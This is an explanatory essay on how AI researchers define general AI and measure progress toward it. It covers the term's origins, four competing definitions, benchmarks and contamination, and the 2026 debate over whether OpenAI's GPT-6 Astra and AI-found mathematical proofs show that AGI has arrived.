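# How AI Researchers Describe and Measure Progress Toward General AI

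## What general AI means and how its progress is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, means AI with broad human-level ability, unlike a system that does only one thing well. Several leading AI companies aim to build it, and researchers have argued for more than two decades about what would count as reaching it.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of small abstract games without instructions. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and ended the briefing with the words quoted in the headline. The test's makers, ARC Prize, gave the same score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and called it a major milestone, but added that they were "not claiming that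 it is AGI."

### Where the term came from

AI researchers have promised machines with human-like intelligence since the field began in the 1950s, as Chollet recalls in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and thinking machines would make any military stand-off between equals unstable, because a side that began arming slightly late would fall behind exponentially. He defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could stand in for people "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace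 human brains in jobs like running a mine or planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes a version of this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it read much less like a warning.

The people who popularized the phrase did not know of Gubrud's paper. In 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ), Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this title too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he said in MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil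 already used. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he rejected it because it seemed to needlessly insult other people's systems by implying they were weak, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. He liked the new term's echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He also conceded that no real intelligence is totally general, and that nobody has a totally clear idea what intelligence is.

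Other researchers took up the term out of frustration. Deep Blue, a chess program, had beaten the grandmaster Garry Kasparov, and some in the field felt that their colleagues had settled for mastering single games. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that AGI was a way "to try to get back to that original goal". Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term in the same article as a pejorative that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. She has a point, because some of the "narrow" work, including game-playing, later contributed to more general AI.

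The meaning of AGI has narrowed since then. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of the field, expected that a machine would soon be able to read Shakespeare and "grease a car". Robots proved bad at handling laundry and doorknobs, and Mitchell notes that definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the definition narrowed from any task a person can do, to any task a person can do at a computer, to most of the economically valuable tasks among those. Critics have also made the standard harder to meet. Chollet quotes Pamela McCorduck's complaint that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this was not thinking.

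### Four working definitions

The current dispute over what AGI means centres on four definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of labour, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, it doesn't matter how a system acquired its skills or whether it could learn new ones, so someone checking the claim would look at its performance in jobs. People could disagree about what counts as "most" and whether manual jobs are included. OpenAI now relies less on the term AGI than it did when it wrote the charter in 2018, judging by the new company principles described in heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

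In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth, so excelling in one area does not make up for a gap in another. Their list of abilities comes from the tests that psychologists use on people, but leaves out motor skills and touch. They describe this standard as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". The list also omits specialised professional know-how, and they do not offer the score as a prediction of automation.

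ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", so what a system already knows hardly matters. The idea goes back to François Chollet, who created the first ARC test. He argued in 2019 that developers can make a system skilled at any given task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone tells us little about a system's intelligence. He focuses instead on how much experience a learner needs.

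Legg also co-wrote the last of the four. In 2007, he and Marcus Hutter condensed about seventy published definitions of intelligence into one, which Chollet quotes. It defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be anything an agent acts in, such as a video game or a kitchen. The definition includes no reference to humans and no pass mark. It can be used to rank systems, but anyone who uses it to claim AGI has to decide how wide a range is wide enough.

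Suppose a company builds an AI that can do most paid work. It drafts contracts, keeps accounts and writes software better than the people who now do those jobs, and it also drives trucks and runs warehouse robots. It learned all this from enormous archives of people's work. It forgets each day's events overnight, so staff have to explain the same preferences to it every morning. It needs a hundred thousand practice rounds of an unfamiliar card game to reach the level a person reaches in an evening.

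A system that does most jobs better than people, but cannot store new long-term memories or learn an unfamiliar card game, is AGI by OpenAI's charter. If it could work only at a computer, the verdict would depend on whether "work" in the charter includes physical work. The system is not AGI by the well-educated-adult definition. Hendrycks and colleagues weight ten abilities equally, including storing new long-term memories, and reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, so a system that stores none can score at most 90%. They gave GPT-5 zero for this ability in 2025. The system also fails ARC Prize's definition because it cannot learn the card game. It probably scores high on Legg and Hutter's scale, since most people would count a whole economy of jobs as a wide range of environments, though each environment it has not trained for would lower its score. Conversely, a machine with the learning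 ability of a bright sixteen-year-old, and as little work experience, might satisfy ARC Prize's definition on its first day but OpenAI's charter only after years of training.

### The tools of measurement

The most common way to measure progress is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known right outcomes and a scoring rule. Chollet criticises how the field uses benchmarks, but he grants that they have driven much of its progress, because anyone can cheaply run the same test again on any system. However, developers who focus on one score tend to neglect whatever it doesn't measure. On Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, the winning models are often so specialised for the contest that nobody can use them on the real problem behind it.

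An AI system's test score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The baseline depends on who is tested, and a panel of specialists would produce a different one from the general public. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the general public and used the median number of actions among players who completed each level, excluding those who got stuck. Burnell and colleagues propose instead a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the machine.

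Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which determines what the model can see, remember and use. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Its best score was 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects. Both scores are correct, but the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher one, with a footnote saying that the settings better match real-world performance. Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems, including built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit the awkward consequence that a model could count as more intelligent just because it was given a tool.

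Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. A contaminated score partly measures memory. The usual defence is a held-out test, which works only if its makers keep the questions private. OpenAI's o3 model solved more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems each take professional mathematicians hours to solve. Science News pointed out that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to the test data while developing the model. This access does not prove that o3 trained on the problems, but it makes the score harder to interpret.

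Writing new questions is a better check, and OpenAI did this when testing Astra's cybersecurity skills. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but 39% on a version OpenAI built from flaws from the previous three months. Some of that gap may come from Astra's exposure to the older flaws, and some from the newer flaws being harder or from differences in scoring. The two scores alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, so Astra still did much better than its predecessor on the new questions.

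A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the six models in OpenAI's comparison all score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Saturation is good evidence of progress on the tasks in the test. Whether it is evidence of broader progress depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it was designed to measure. For example, a person who passes the bar exam can usually do a lot that the exam does not cover, but Mitchell warns that one cannot assume this of a machine with a similar score.

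People who make claims about AI are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches outcomes. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Checking this requires a set of forecasts whose outcomes are known, and Sarma and colleagues report that AGI forecasting lacks one. It is therefore currently hard to tell whether a researcher who gives AGI a 70% chance by 2030 is well calibrated or overconfident.

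### Three questions that get confused

Disputes about general AI tend to confuse three questions, which are what a system can do, whether that counts as general intelligence, and when more will come. Hardly anyone disputed Astra's performance in the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who describes the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The two organisations disagreed about whether this was AGI, although Brockman was fairly relaxed about the question. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". ARC Prize's caution also concerns what the model can do. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and further testing could show how well Astra copes where there are neither.

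Forecasts depend on how the forecaster defines general AI. In a 2023 expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap reflects the difference between a machine being able to do a job and an employer giving it the job, which is why the RAND study treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society separately. Rewording a question about the same milestone can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Definitions explain only some of the disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

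Disagreement over how to define general AI may be a sign of progress toward it. People can put off deciding exactly what a distant goal is until they get close to it. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it’s near* compares this to a holiday in New York, where the travellers end up arguing about which Broadway show to see and which seats to book. It concludes that we are so close to AGI that the term has lost its meaning.

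The travel comparison is partly right, because the choice of definition matters in practice only once a system can meet some definitions and not others. Deep Blue would have failed all four, so in 1997 it made little practical difference which one a researcher held. But people disagreed about intelligence long before any machine was near it, so disagreement alone is a poor measure of distance. In 1986, Sternberg and Detterman reported on how two dozen prominent psychologists defined the word, and the answers all differed somewhat. By 2007, Legg and Hutter had collected their seventy definitions. The comparison also assumes that everyone is heading for the same region, which some researchers deny. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research (2025)* argues that the field would do better with several more specific goals, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that there is no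 such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". Even if there is such a region, it may be large. The imaginary contract-drafting system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, but we can't infer from the comparison how much further it would have to go before it could learn a card game in an evening.

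## The view that general AI has already arrived

Some researchers believe that AI is already generally intelligent, and that people overlook this because they demand more of machines than of each other. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), an essay in the journal Nature. The four come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. They focus on large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous amounts of text and power chatbots like ChatGPT.

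### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires breadth, meaning ability in areas as different as mathematics and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. They admit, in a passage that appears in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think we can recognise clear cases without one. For example, people are generally intelligent, but a pocket calculator is not, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

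They then reject several requirements that critics often set for general intelligence. It doesn't require perfection, because even experts have gaps in their own fields, or universality, because no person can do every cognitive task. It need not work like a human mind, since the brain is only one way of building an intelligent system, and it need not exceed human ability. In an article about the essay for the University of California, Erika Johnson quotes Chen's complaint that people in the debate often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

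Chen and colleagues say that we should judge whether machines understand by the same standard we use for people, and that LLMs now meet it. We infer that a colleague understands something from what she says and how she solves problems, without looking inside her head. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for what we have seen. If she can explain a proof, answer questions about it and repair a mistake in it, the best explanation is that she understands it.

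Their conclusion is conditional. LLMs have general intelligence, Chen says, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence". Someone who agrees with Alison Gopnik that general intelligence does not exist, even in people, could accept their reasoning and still deny that AGI has arrived. The essay sets this position aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell a machine from a person. In March 2025, researchers at UC San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The top tier requires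 revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues claimed only that the LLMs of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers, and they don't think general AI requires the third, because hardly any people have reached it.

The Turing test result is weaker evidence than it looks. If judges find a machine more human than the humans, they are probably going by something other than intelligence, such as tone. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig share the essay's conclusion, but they warn against this sort of evidence in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), because we tend to assume fluent writing comes from an intelligent writer. They call this the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after a fictional character whom everyone takes seriously because of how he looks. The expert tier is better evidence because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on its style.

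### Objections and replies

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. One of the best known is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them and must therefore fail on truly new problems. According to Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026), the reply is that models have solved new, unpublished mathematical problems. This is a good answer to the prediction about new problems, which turned out to be false. It is weaker on understanding, since a critic can still maintain that a system solves new problems without understanding them.

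Other critics say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. They consider the demand for a body a bias in favour of humans. Daniel Story, in a comment on the Daily Nous page, finds this puzzling because Chen and colleagues themselves defined AGI by what humans can do. If that includes motor control, the alien may be intelligent without meeting that definition. Chen and colleagues could answer that catching a ball is not a cognitive task. That would make the definition consistent, but much would then depend on which tasks they count as cognitive.

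They accept that LLMs do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task. They compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter, thinks this reasoning is too hasty, because on one plausible view general intelligence includes forming new goals when the situation changes. The Oracle would then be intelligent but not generally intelligent.

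LLMs also need far more examples than a child does to learn a concept. Those who think general AI has arrived reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is as good a player as one who took a single year. But Chollet defines intelligence as learning efficiency, so by his definition the one-year player would presumably be more intelligent, if both started at the same level and practiced the same amount each year. The reply is therefore convincing only to people who already reject that definition.

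Another difficulty is that each example shows only that general intelligence is possible without one particular ability. Hawking could barely move, but he chose his own research problems and remembered what he had worked on the day before. Perhaps an LLM can be generally intelligent without a body, goals of its own or lasting memory, but the examples alone don't show that it can lack all three at once.

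### General before it is good

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the models of 2023, though much weaker than later ones, were already general AI. They conceded that these models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but held that a machine can be general long before it works well. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but its users could program it with loops and conditional instructions, so it could do kinds of calculation that earlier machines could not.

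They find the models general in five respects. The models cover any topic that people write about online, perform many kinds of task, handle images and sometimes sound as well as text, and converse in dozens of languages. The fifth respect, which they call instructability, is the most important to their argument. A model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, or just from a description. One of their examples is the invented word "equiantonyms", for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A user can ask a model for some even if the word is new to it. By contrast, MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, dealt only with bacterial infections. Its designers had to foresee its task, whereas people give LLMs tasks that no designer thought of.

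Agüera y Arcas and Norvig want to judge general intelligence with a scorecard of many dimensions instead of a yes or no. This is in slight tension with their title, "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here," which is a yes-or-no claim. They reconcile the two by saying that there is a real break between narrow and general systems, and that progress after the break is a matter of degree. Someone who sets the bar higher could agree about the break and still say that AGI was a long way off. On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues later published, GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT in 2023, scores 27%.

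The 2023 claim is also limited to information tasks that humans can do, that people can pose and answer in ordinary language, and whose results someone can measure. This excludes physical tasks such as laundry. It also excludes much office work, such as judging whether a new business partner is trustworthy, where it may take years to find out whether the judgment was right.

Both sets of arguments include an explanation of why people resist them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attribute the resistance to doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a wish to keep humans special, and worries about the economy. They consider the first of these healthy. Belkin says the topic is emotionally charged because it challenges human exceptionalism. These explanations may well be true of some critics, but a critic with a bad motive can still be right to reject the claim.

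### The claims of September 2026

The view reached a much wider public in September 2026, with less argument behind it. At Astra's launch on 3 September, Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He thought people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to this model. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* reports that he particularly emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer, such as by filling out forms and working through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. According to Fried, he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition of AGI.

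Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, posted "AGI has arrived". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, also thought the evidence fell short, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but added that it was "sort of" here.

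Neither man's announcement included a definition, a test or a threshold for general AI. The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, tried to supply these. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the launch, presents Astra's results alongside the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing. The Society notes that none of these tests is generally accepted.

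Astra itself had been tested on many recent benchmarks. Besides its ARC-AGI-3 scores, it reached 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For two of the oldest proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to originate something that its designers cannot explain by its design. On some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence, nobody had directly evaluated Astra.

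The OSWorld score is directly relevant to Brockman's case because he singled out computer use. A score of 72.6% leaves plenty of room for improvement, but without a human baseline it is hard to say whether an ordinary office worker would do better.

Within days of the announcements, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed proof that would settle the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The proof looks like the kind of achievement Chen and colleagues had put in their top tier. But an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society concludes that the proof is relevant to what OpenAI as a whole can build, but that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

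The internal model that made the discovery was not part of Astra, so the discovery cannot show that Astra is AGI, though it is still impressive that Astra checked the proof. Similarly, a hospital can remove an appendix and audit its own accounts, but that doesn't mean its surgeon can do the audit. If a company offered several models as one product that passed each task to the right model, it would be fair to credit the combination with all their abilities.

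The same point applies to some of the other evidence. The Turing test results come from earlier GPT models, not Astra, although a successor would probably do as well. Chen and colleagues also combine results from several systems. GPT-4.5 did well in the Turing test, but other models won the olympiad gold medals. This probably matters little for their argument, because one model could take all the tests. It matters more when the claim is that a particular model has reached general AI.

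### What could count against the view

Whether general AI has arrived depends largely on the definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a critical response to the Nature essay, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The objection is fair, because "general intelligence" has a loose everyday meaning, while people who say "AGI" often have a stricter standard in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 57% only months before the essay declared that AGI was here. The two groups could agree about nearly everything GPT-5 can do and still disagree about whether its lack of long-term memory disqualifies it. David Duffy, commenting on the Daily Nous page, compares LLMs to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages memory. He doesn't think such a deficit means a person lacks general intelligence.

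Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That seems a better reason to withhold judgement than to deny that Astra has achieved it.

Single failures are unlikely to refute the view. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure there are trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but Chen and colleagues never claimed that LLMs can do everything. They say that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, and we don't call people unintelligent for it. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage offer a more definite test, which a system passes by completing at least eight of ten varied tasks. Forrester objects that several of the tasks seem to require superintelligence rather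 than AGI, so failing them might not count against the view either.

A broad pattern of failure would be more damaging to this view. If LLMs did well on published problems in many fields but badly on new ones of the same difficulty, memory would explain their success better than intelligence does. Astra's lower score on OpenAI's newer set of software flaws is weak evidence of such a pattern. The Navier–Stokes proof is evidence against it, at least for the model that found the proof.

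People disagree about whether facts about a system's inner workings could also count as evidence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject any criticism that says an AGI must be built in a certain way. They say that if a system passes a good test without being intelligent, we should fix the test. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, however, argue in their published reply to the Nature essay that benchmark success does not by itself entail general intelligence. Marcus gives a longer version of this argument in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

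The philosopher Tim Maudlin takes the argument further in another comment on the Daily Nous page. He imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed message. It would pass any test conducted through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. This is a good objection to defining intelligence as behaviour, but a weaker one to inferring intelligence from behaviour, because such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe and so can't explain what any real machine does. Maudlin answers that LLMs show how an unintelligent system of practical size can produce good replies, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

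His better argument uses an analogy with fruit. In a grocery store, we can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if we knew that many people had spent years making things that look like apples. Similarly, the fact that engineers trained LLMs on human writing is a good reason to discount fluent conversation. It is a much weaker reason to discount a proof that no human had written, because the LLM had nothing to copy.

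## The view that success on tasks does not show general intelligence

Maudlin's fake apples illustrate a wider worry that two things can look alike but have quite different origins. Marcus shares this worry with Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, and Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour. In a long essay published in February 2026 alongside their short reply in Nature, the three argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. A system that gives the answers an intelligent person would give may therefore lack the judgment that the person used to reach them.

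### Pigeons and a horse

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors take this lesson from psychology. Behaviourists studied behaviour without referring to mental states, and cognitive psychologists later found that this left too much out. Their example is a 1964 experiment in which Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but Quattrociocchi and his co-authors say this doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly about anything outside the task. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, draws the same parallel with behaviourism. He thinks that Turing, by replacing "Can machines think?" with a behavioural test, also decided what kind of evidence would count, and that this has constrained AI research for seventy years.

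The pigeons are a slightly awkward example because if one could also describe each photograph and explain why the people in it looked worried, we would think it much more intelligent, and we would have learned this from its behaviour. The experiment shows that one narrow test is poor evidence of general ability. Chen and colleagues already accept this, so they require breadth.

Melanie Mitchell uses the example of Clever Hans in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a lecture she gave at a large AI conference in 2025. Hans was a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Many experts believed he could, partly because he answered correctly even when his trainer was away. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the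 questioner's face. Hans was stopping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression. Pfungst worked this out from the horse's behavior alone, by designing tests in which a horse that could count would act differently from one that could read faces. Mitchell complains that AI researchers rarely design tests like these.

Her own group tried it with ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that each rely on a simple concept, such as horizontal and vertical. They asked three models, including OpenAI's o3, for each solution and the rule behind it. When a model's solution was right, its rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules relied on the numbers that encoded the colours, which a person looking at the picture would never see. Accuracy alone therefore made the models look better at abstract reasoning than they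 were. When the models worked from images, accuracy sometimes made them look worse than they were, because they stated the right rule but got the solution wrong by misjudging the size of the grid.

Mitchell doesn't think better puzzles would be enough. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), she says cognitive scientists think of intelligence as "much broader than just solving tasks". The article's examples include learning quickly from other people and working out how tasks fit together.

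### How people and models judge news sites

The essay's main evidence about LLMs comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-wrote. The researchers asked six models to classify 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages, then compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, an organisation whose experts rate news sites by explicit rules. The models recognised 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, and two models classified about a third of these as unreliable.

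Some models did almost as well without the homepages. On a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the web address, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. This suggests that the models were partly recalling what they had learned about each outlet in training, although people also judge well-known newspapers by reputation.

In the second part of the study, 50 Italian adults with no training in fact-checking followed the same procedure as a team of AI agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both groups chose five criteria from a list of six, ranked them, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked openness about ownership in their top three, while people often ranked it last and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. Loru and colleagues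 conclude that LLMs replace human judgment with statistical approximation. They call the result "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification.

This is weaker support for the essay than it first appears, because its argument requires a case where people and models reach the same verdicts in different ways. The models' verdicts mostly agreed with those of NewsGuard's experts, but the study compared the models' criteria with those of untrained volunteers. The agents rejected 77% of the sites that the volunteers considered reliable, and the volunteers' verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's. Loru and colleagues also point out that professional fact-checkers look at who owns a site, so the agents' criteria may have been closer to the experts' than the volunteers' were.

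The essay also says that people often withheld judgment when the evidence was mixed, while the models remained confident. The main text of the study does not report this, and the volunteers had to answer yes or no. The study's conclusions about how the models reach their verdicts are inferences from the models' behaviour (their ratings, rankings and keywords). This is a reasonable way to study a process, but it fits poorly with the view that we can learn little about process from behaviour.

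### Are people and models both black boxes?

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to judging people and LLMs by the same behavioural standard. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, and our concept of intelligence comes from human minds. By contrast, engineers built LLMs and trained them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what LLMs do without supposing that they understand anything. We have no such alternative explanation when a colleague explains a proof.

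This directly challenges Chen and colleagues, because an inference to the best explanation fails if there is a better one. But next-token prediction explains less than Vannacci thinks. It describes what the training rewarded, not what the model learned to do to get the reward. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for having surviving descendants, but that doesn't explain how a person multiplies 17 by 24, or show whether she understands multiplication. Similarly, a model that correctly predicts the next line of a new proof might be doing anything from recall to reasoning.

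Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but says that establishing it would require evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. It is hard to see how any computer could meet this condition, since everything it does follows from its program and its inputs. People might not meet it either if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, unless we count people as intelligent by definition.

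### Two claims that people run together

The February 2026 blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* reproduces Capraro's summary of the case against Chen and colleagues. Two of his points are that doing well on benchmarks is different from handling novelty, and that the same output can come from "totally different epistemic pipelines". The first is empirical, because it implies that current systems will fail at certain things, while the second is conceptual and would be true even if they never failed.

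Suppose two students get full marks in an exam, but one of them memorised the answers. The conceptual claim is that the marks alone can't show which student did this, and the empirical claim is that the student who memorised will fail when the questions change. If both then pass ten exams on new material, the conceptual claim is still true, but it no longer gives much reason to suspect either student.

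*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) lists seven differences between human and machine judgment, including both kinds of claim. One difference is metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Researchers can test at least part of this by comparing how sure a model says it is with how often it is right. Another is experience, and it is less clear that lacking it would affect a model's answers.

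*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the claim that AGI has arrived to functionalism, a theory of mind. Functionalists hold that something is a belief because of the role it plays, including how it combines with other beliefs to guide action. But a functionalist can also care about mechanism. Although Maudlin's enormous table of replies would produce all the right answers, nothing in it plays the role of a belief, so a functionalist can deny that it thinks.

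The February essay's empirical claim was that LLMs lacked persistent goals, struggled with long chains of reasoning, and needed people to set their tasks and correct their work. By then AI had solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the essay treated these proofs as isolated results. It cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that they mainly reflected fast search and recombination of existing techniques. It added that some Erdős problems were open because they were obscure rather than deep.

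### The mathematics of 2026

AI disproved the mathematical part of this claim before the year ended. In May, it disproved an Erdős conjecture that had been open for 80 years. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to reach their Navier–Stokes solution, which was announced in September. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds more results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026) that an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis later that month. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve certain logic problems must grow exponentially with their size. In November, AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

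The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns. According to the conjecture, even if some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked on the problem since about 2009. Aaronson, who is married to her, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found the paper horribly written, but said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Such proofs use codes, which are systematic ways of representing information, to make errors detectable.

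Her later opinion is better evidence because by then she had spent weeks studying the proof with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. She still identifies the innovation as a new code construction in a talk abstract that Aaronson also published. Such a construction is hard to describe as just a fast search through existing techniques.

The Riemann proof is a more mixed case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of their contributions. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right place to apply them. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof builds on an argument by Stepanov that settled a version of the hypothesis for function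 fields, which behave in some ways like the ordinary numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times a root repeats, which is hard to find among whole numbers. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of other constructions, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

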